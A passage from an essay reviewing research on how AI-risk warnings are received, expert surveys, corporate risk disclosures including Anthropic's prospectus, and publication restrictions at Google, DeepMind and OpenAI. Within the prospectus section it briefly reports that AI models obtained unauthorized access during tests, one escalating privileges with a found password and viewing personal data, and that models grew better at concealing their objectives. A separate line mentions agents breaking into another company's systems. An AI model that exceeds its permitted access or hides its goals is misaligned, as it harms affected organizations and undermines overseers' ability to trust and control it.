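| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers should trust a number somewhat less once they learn that it is imprecise. An institution has more reason to fear losing readers' trust in the institution itself, but giving a numerical range barely reduced that trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants.

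The result also held for a politically contested number. People with negative attitudes toward immigration trusted migration figures less than others did, but both groups reacted to the uncertainty the same way. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but trusted the statisticians and the journalist as much as before.

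On its own, the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how certain readers thought a figure was, compared with a figure that had no qualifier. Writers can later point to such a hedge to defend themselves, even though it doesn't convey uncertainty to readers.

These experiments were about present facts, while warnings about AI are forecasts. Still, one article gave a wide range, from 17,000 to 215,000, for a drop in unemployment of 116,000, and trust in the figure did not fall detectably. The wording may also matter less than the table suggests, since "somewhat higher or lower" gives less information than a range and readers may have been reacting to that.

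The best-known experiment on uncertainty in forecasts is by Lauren Howe and colleagues, who showed 1,174 American adults a prediction about sea level. They ran it in 2013 and published the results in 2019. One group read only that scientists expected a rise of about 4 feet in the next century. A second group also read that the rise could be as much as 7 feet, and a third that it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. Giving both limits instead of only the single figure raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (De Witte, 2019).

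Half the participants also read a passage saying that storm surges could worsen the damage unpredictably. When the passage followed the full range, high trust fell to 4.9 points below its level for the single figure. Giesbrecht explains in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the passage made no difference to trust after the other two predictions.

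Howe and colleagues concluded that people accept uncertainty with limits but react badly to uncertainty without them. If so, AI experts have a problem, because much of their uncertainty has no agreed limits. Bengio's "I really don't know" was candid, but it may have reduced trust in him more than a range would have.

The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears. The 1,174 participants were split among six versions, so only about 200 people read each one, and chance could explain much of a gap of five or eight points. The storm passage also described the sea surging as high as 20 feet and suddenly flooding cities, so readers may have objected to the frightening description rather than the admission of ignorance.

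Averages also hide disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies of official risk estimates, in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence and between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Official caution can even increase trust when experts disagree. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes a Canadian study of a fictitious microbe in tap water, in which trust in the government was marginally higher when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

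### Readers' numbers for official words

Institutions often express a probability as a fixed phrase when they could give a numerical range. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed 223 people 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the phrases in them conveyed. Participants' answers differed from the IPCC's own scale even when they could see it, and varied with their beliefs about climate change.

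Budescu and other colleagues repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014. Readers everywhere tended to place the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

This error makes the IPCC's firmest conclusions sound too weak and improbable catastrophes sound too likely. If readers moved every probability a third of the way toward 50%, for example, they would take a 95% certain finding to be 80% certain, and a danger with a 5% chance to have a 20% chance, four times the intended probability.

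If an AI assessment adopted the IPCC's scale and called a loss of control "very unlikely", lay readers might therefore come away more worried than its writers were, even though the writers had withheld nothing. Printing "0–10%" next to the phrase could reduce this distortion, but people can misunderstand numbers too. Research cited by van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on climate change and gun laws affected how they read ambiguous numerical ranges on those subjects.

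### Taking a side on policy

Many scientists will describe a danger but won't say what governments should do about it, because they fear losing credibility. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed Americans one of six statements by a climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. Participants found the scientist about as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he only gave information. They found him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the statements significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

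The exception suggests that people rate a scientist lower for advocating a policy they dislike, rather than for having an opinion, but one unpopular policy is weak evidence for a general rule. An AI researcher who calls for an international ban on superintelligence might get the same reaction as a scientist who advocates nuclear power, but might not if the ban is popular.

*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that advocacy could damage a scientist's standing with the public or lead colleagues to doubt the scientist's ability to produce objective knowledge. Experiments on the public don't measure the reactions of colleagues, who review papers and sit on hiring committees. *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists’ media statements* adds that many scientists who are convinced that advocacy is important still refrain from it,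 and that women in particular fear for their credibility.

Voicing a personal judgment of the danger is also different from advocating a policy. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (2025) notes that researchers know less about how personal views and feelings affect a climate scientist's credibility. Hinton's "wild guess" of 10% to 20% is a personal judgment of this kind.

AI researchers may also start with less goodwill than climate scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) found that Americans viewed AI science and AI scientists more negatively than climate science or science in general, and that these views had not improved between 2024 and 2025. The strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. Scientists who warn of such consequences might gain trust because they share the public's concern, or lose it because they work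 in AI.

Even if speaking out does a scientist no harm, it may not achieve much. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) described climate protests to 2,856 Americans. Contrary to their predictions, support for oil and gas drilling did not fall when an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest.

### Blunt messages about AI

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

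The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people still rated as more likely than existential risks.

One result favored the critics in May but did not recur in June, when there were more participants. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In June, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

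Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought soon after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that their study leaves open whether such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Legislatures have limited time in each session, so it is harder for them to take up two issues at once than for a person to worry about both.

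Arguments for AI risk seem to change people's views only slightly. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed Americans one of eleven arguments and asked before and after how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

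In an earlier round with counterarguments printed below the arguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. An argument meant as a control, which said only that AI might contribute to music production, was among the three that people found most compelling. Grace called the poll "small and scrappy", and the reaction to the music argument is a good reason not to rely on small differences between the other arguments.

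The argument that experts give human extinction substantial credence, for example 5%, did worst. Before reading any argument, participants had given a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. A commenter on the poll suggested that participants then moved their answers toward the experts' figure. If that is right, an institution that withholds its experts' estimates for fear of causing panic could be leaving the public more frightened than the experts are. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "<1%" than when they typed a number, so the 11% is a rough measure of what they believed.

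In March 2026, a much friendlier audience heard a much blunter message. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the average estimate of existential risk from largely unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates.

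Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The event did not backfire with this audience, but they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group. Some may also have given the answer they thought was expected.

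Campaigners trying to mobilize the wider public have found extinction a poor theme. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes. They showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

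This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages persuaded anyone or put them off. Even a message that ranks last of six may work better than no message. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low ranking partly to people avoiding reminders of death, but they did not test that explanation. All four work for organizations that campaign, advise on policy or run communications, and they started from the view that AI's risks require public mobilization.

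The most recent tests suggest that the evidence behind a warning matters more than how frightening it is. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious had focus groups of conservatives and liberals rate messages using dials. One message was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

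In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible to them. However, Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, it also changed other passages, and its summary does not quantify the effect. Conservatives' distrust of the executives fits the AI Impacts poll, in which expert opinion was the least persuasive argument.

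People can become more worried about AI without changing what they want governments to do. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people various dates between 2026 and 2060 for when transformative AI might arrive. Earlier dates made them slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for measures such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In the Engagious groups, support for six safety policies did not depend on whether people feared a catastrophe. An organization could therefore campaign for such policies, perhaps successfully, without mentioning extinction, but the public would not learn what its staff believed.

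### Legislators, employers and funders

The experiments suggest that people who warn of an unlikely disaster are penalized, as they fear, when it doesn't happen. They give much less support to the fear that the public will turn against a speaker for giving a range, supporting a popular policy or mentioning extinction. But the participants were not the people who can do the most harm to a researcher's career, and those people may react differently.

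A small average effect can be serious for someone who needs several people's approval. Suppose 15% of readers take a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. A scientist addressing the public loses only that minority of the audience, but one whose grant application must satisfy five independent reviewers has about a 56% chance of getting at least one who reacts badly. A single hostile reviewer may be enough to get the application rejected.

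Professional audiences may be more tolerant of doubt. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was very certain. Officials and funders who assess forecasts for a living might react the same way, although they might also want a definite answer they can defend to their superiors.

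The local officials in the study by Caviola and colleagues were imagining how it would feel to give a warning, so their answers don't show how they would treat someone who brought them one. Soares and other campaigners describe officials who welcomed bluntness, but officials who were put off may have stopped taking meetings. Some legislators do want to hear such warnings. In September 2026, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening colleagues for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Most experiments on AI messages took place before extinction warnings became this prominent in politics, and audiences may react differently now.

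Employers differ most from the people in these studies. Survey participants only have to decide whether to believe a stranger's warning, but a company may believe its own employee's warning and still object because customers, investors or a plaintiff's lawyer could read it too.

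## What experts say in surveys and what companies write in official filings

No published study compares what a frontier AI company's staff privately believe about AI's dangers with what the company says officially. Researchers have instead surveyed experts, many of them at universities, and studied official documents, mostly from firms that don't develop advanced AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

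In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance. The survey predates most of the progress in AI agents.

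A later survey seems to show the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey from the summer of 2024, which invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to answer an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. They concluded that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and make it more extreme than researchers' own opinions.

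The two results are compatible because a person's main worry need not be the worst outcome they consider possible. A researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance and widespread fraud a 95% chance could sensibly name fraud. The share naming existential risk also depends on how answers were coded, since the separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) could include people worried about much the same danger. Adding these categories to existential risk would bring the total to at most about 10%, since some answers may fall into more than one category.

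O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides their uncertainty. The objection is fair, but an open question about researchers' single greatest worry also leaves out information, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and one who thinks it impossible could give the same answer.

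Low response rates weaken both surveys. The later survey's reported rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started it, and the 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer, but nobody knows whether that made the surveys overstate or understate experts' concern.

The 2024 survey also found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If a company's statements sound calmer than those of academics, its staff may simply be less worried.

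### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

Specialists in AI risk give higher estimates, though often for less extreme events. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 participants included risk staff at large companies, employees of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

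The experts rated 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments would take no new precautions. For 18 of them, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to spread copies of itself, the average was 21.5%. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions instead, five risks remained above 10%.

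In this study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. One severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert could think such a catastrophe likely and extinction very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at only about 3%.

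Anonymity should have reduced the experts' fear of looking foolish, so their answers are probably closer to what they privately believe than signed statements would be. But the experts could still persuade one another between rounds, so the final averages don't represent 272 independent opinions.

In February 2026 the organizers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk asked attendees, mostly leaders in AI safety and related fields, how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One critic pointed out that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas. The 25% is also not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, because the question covered every cause and included disempowerment,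 and some respondents said that losing control of the future need not be a disaster if human values survived.

The same people gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so when someone expects such AI is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is.

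*The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the American public, has the same limitation. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. An employee who expects such a discovery might welcome or dread it, so the 91% figure doesn't show how dangerous Anthropic's staff think AI is.

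### Risk warnings in annual reports

American public companies must describe their most significant business risks in an annual filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "machine learning" and "deepfake". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

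About 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Such a company might sincerely fear fraud by criminals who use AI, or its lawyers might have copied a sentence from a competitor's filing, and these cases look the same in a keyword count.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read and labelled 444 sentences from the filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. On average, a filing contained 11 sentences about legal risks and eight about competition, but only five about risks to society. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities or job losses caused by AI. The technology firms tended to blame societal risks on other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in building it. The researchers suggest that fear of legal liability may discourage companies from admitting their systems' limitations,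 but they did not interview anyone who had written a filing.

They also found a lot of boilerplate (language so general that almost any company could use it) but did not measure it. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to measure it in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain. Their software picked out paragraphs containing AI terms, and a language model labelled each one as describing, for example, a use of AI, a risk or an actual harm. The model then rated warnings at one of three levels. The table shows its ratings for the 643 reports published in 2025 that mentioned AI as a risk.

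| Level | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | AI is changing quickly and may affect the business | 11% |
| Moderate | AI regulation may affect the company's legal obligations | 79% |
| Substantive | The company has set aside £5 million to make three high-risk AI systems comply with EU law by a stated date | 10% |

Of the 2025 reports, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% earned the top rating. The second figure can exclude reports that contain a detailed warning, because each report received the rating that most of its paragraphs had. A report with one detailed warning and three vague ones would count as moderate.

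The test also does not measure candor. To earn the top rating, a warning had to describe a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A company that wrote "we think there is a 10% chance that our product will kill everyone, and we have no plan to prevent it" would be admitting that it had no controls, so it might well rate below one that described its budget for complying with a regulation.

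Jaworski and Sutton give several possible reasons for the vagueness. Annual reports may favor general language, boards may not yet understand AI, and companies may mention it only to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Companies may also be vague on purpose, because a specific admission could invite lawsuits or alarm investors. Only this last reason would clearly be reticence.

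The annual reports almost never described actual harm. The model tagged passages in seven of the 9,821 reports as describing harm, but Jaworski and Sutton read these passages and found real incidents caused by AI in only four of the seven reports. They attribute the low number mainly to where companies report incidents, since regulators and courts may hear about failures that annual reports omit.

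### Expert worries and company silence

*Unmitigated?*, which found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, comes closest to comparing what experts believe with what companies say. It shares authors and a list of 24 risks with the Delphi study. The team gathered 539 annual reports, policies and other public documents from 200 companies. A language model matched passages to the risks, and a person checked the evidence before deciding whether a company had acknowledged each one.

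Of the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI and 35% acknowledged the risk of weapons and cyberattacks. Only 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged that AI could concentrate power or that a race between developers could make AI less safe. The number of companies that acknowledged a risk had no clear relationship to how severe the Delphi experts considered it.

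This mismatch does not show that the companies are being reticent, because the Delphi experts' beliefs are not those of the companies' staff. The sample of companies also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because the team chose from companies that were already publicly traded in December 2025.

The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies are a better test. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment (AI pursuing goals that people did not intend). However, the team excluded most interviews and speeches, and also model cards, the documents in which developers describe the abilities and dangers of individual models. A developer that discussed misalignment at length in a model card could still have been counted as silent.

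### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus, released on October 26, 2026, that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies rarely make such statements to prospective investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94. The risk factors section contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

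Anthropic also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator privileges, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also wrote that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

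Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid", but two days after its release the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued nearly the opposite in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and played down the danger "quite a lot". He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

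The two writers judged Anthropic's warning by different standards. It is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses, but milder than what Anthropic's own people have said. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry.

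The sentence about existential risk describes how severe the outcome could be but gives no probability. Anthropic acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization", so investors learn that some of its people are worried, but not how many or whether the company agrees with them. It also warned that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Hubinger's remark is blunter because it describes a plan that is missing now rather than a problem that may arise later.

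### Why the law rewards long lists

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's filing misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show they investigated the facts with reasonable care.

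Fear of blame therefore encourages warnings in a prospectus, although it discourages them in many other settings. Suppose a company could face a $4 billion claim for leaving out a danger that later occurred, while mentioning it would put off some investors and cost the company $1 million. The company should then include any danger with more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of occurring.

A reader of that company's list would learn very little about how likely each danger is, because a danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance and one with a 1 in 3 chance would both appear on it, perhaps in the same words. Length makes this worse, since Anthropic's risk factors would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. The SEC discourages generic warnings and requires a summary of no more than two pages when the section exceeds 15 pages, but it doesn't make companies estimate the probability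 of each danger.

Lawyers also have reason to prefer "may" and "could", because these words commit the company to very little. But they can mislead if the event has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Facebook had described the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it already knew of a case. Rulings like this give companies a reason to disclose actual incidents, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity tests.

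The law mainly gives companies reason to disclose lesser events that could reduce the share price. It gives them less reason to warn of extinction, because no shareholders would survive to sue. Anthropic wrote, for example, that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models had not caused it. Its blunter sentence about humanity may have more to do with its history of such warnings. Investors who had heard Amodei's estimate could have called the prospectus misleading if it had ignored the subject.

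### Speaking before a share offering

Securities law also restricts what a company can say outside its prospectus. Before a company files publicly, it generally may not offer its shares, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly to include publicity that raises interest in them. The law does allow short factual notices. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it cited the rule for such notices, said it had not yet set the price or number of shares, and stated that the announcement was not an offer to sell securities.

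After the public filing, executives can promote the shares in person, but written offers must generally meet the legal requirements for a prospectus. The company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives customers throughout the process. If it breaks the rules, it may have to delay the sale or buy back shares. In 2004, Google reprinted a Playboy interview with its founders in its prospectus because the magazine had published it just before the offering.

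A cautious lawyer may want staff to keep quiet about AI risk during a share offering, even though the rules on public statements exist mainly to prevent hype and a researcher who says that AI might kill everyone is not promoting the shares. A buyer could use any difference between staff remarks and the prospectus to argue that the prospectus was misleading. For example, an employee's public estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe could be awkward for a company whose filing gave no figure.

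Anthropic's staff spoke publicly despite these concerns. Hubinger gave his estimate about seven weeks before the company released its prospectus. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked that the company would have to list as risk factors that its employees were free to post on social media and that they might quit if it stopped them from scaring everyone.

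### Different people, questions and audiences

Survey questions are usually about whether AI could harm humanity, while filings describe what could harm shareholders. Experts and companies can therefore name different risks even if everyone is candid. The Delphi experts ranked concentration of power among the most severe risks, but a company that gained that power would probably make its shareholders richer. Its managers could believe the danger to society was grave and still see no reason to list it as a danger to investors. Anthropic did write that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society.

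An anonymous survey respondent can write "25%" without having to defend the figure, and some may choose a high number to encourage regulation or a low one to discourage it. But the people who draft a prospectus must expect a hostile lawyer to read every sentence. A survey answer may therefore be bolder than a filing without reflecting its author's beliefs more accurately.

Comparing statements by the same person avoids some of these problems. As chief executive, Amodei had to sign the prospectus, so investors who know his personal estimate of AI risk can see what the official warning left out. Executives at most companies have never published an estimate, so investors cannot make this comparison for them.

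## Publication review, contracts and political pressure at AI companies

AI companies can edit or block their researchers' papers, and their contracts can restrict what employees say after they leave. Reporters have uncovered cases of both since 2020, mostly through leaked emails and interviews with current and former staff. The papers in these cases were mainly about bias, privacy, jobs and flaws in particular products. Few were about human extinction, a danger that several of the same companies discuss openly.

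### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing checks of its scientists' papers for trade secrets. According to *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as facial analysis. The review covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, religion and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

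Reuters identified three papers that Google had asked authors to soften. One was about recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. A draft warned that these systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. The published paper replaces this warning with a claim that is compatible with it but closer to advertising: the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

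In a paper on translation, the authors toned down a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before Google published it.

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote that third paper, later described the edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he wrote that company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said they also had to delete references to Google technology and the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone, and said it had edited the paper thoroughly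 because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

Google's explanation might account for removing "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it doesn't account well for removing "concerns". The deleted finding matters more than either word, because readers who know that a company's lawyers edited a paper can discount its bland tone but can't guess a missing result.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

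Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the emails in which Gebru and Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, gave their accounts.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, those teams only asked for updates. Then a senior manager ordered her to retract the paper by the following week. Google would not tell her who had criticized it, and her manager could only read the criticisms to her from a confidential document.

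Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. He said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone Dean had consulted. Dean said Google had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. She had asked to negotiate, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

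Authors can usually fix missing research by citing it, and Dean didn't explain in his email why the paper needed to be withdrawn rather than revised. He later made the more serious criticism that the paper used data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru defended the citation. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, so the dispute is weaker evidence about that policy than the three softened papers are.

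Despite the order, a version of the paper appeared online in January 2021 without Google's name on it. The dispute had already made it famous. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Google then fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files outside the company. Mitchell said she had done so to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's firing.

At a staff meeting that February, Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked another research director to clarify the rules. Managers promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reported that the company had changed its review process "to increase consistency and transparency". Google could still stop a paper after these changes.

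### Later restrictions at DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish by introducing a stricter review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from using its discoveries. The report relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

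Delaying a paper about a new technique protects a trade secret without hiding a danger. But ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers also blocked papers that compared Google's Gemini models unfavorably with competitors. That is closer to institutional reticence. In some cases they also blocked papers revealing flaws in other companies' systems, for fear of seeming hostile. If every company blocked both kinds of paper, the public would hear little about any model's flaws from the people best able to find them.

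DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and some had left because of it. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The firm that compiled the figures thought the publication rules might have contributed to the decline. Staff interviewed by Nolan also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the rules may explain only a little of it.

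OpenAI's researchers have also complained about limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because the publishing constraints had "become too much". He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2023 chief executive Sam Altman berated Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

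In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing its economists' unfavorable findings, such as evidence of job losses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees had left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was in effect becoming an advocacy arm of the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his departure followed growing frustration. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also build solutions.

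The economists reported through OpenAI's chief economist to the executive in charge of public affairs. Under that arrangement, they published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. This may be correct, but readers who see only the favorable results can't work out AI's net effect on workers. No withheld OpenAI study has become public, so outsiders can't judge how important the missing findings were or whether the company had good scientific reasons to withhold them.

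### Unwritten papers

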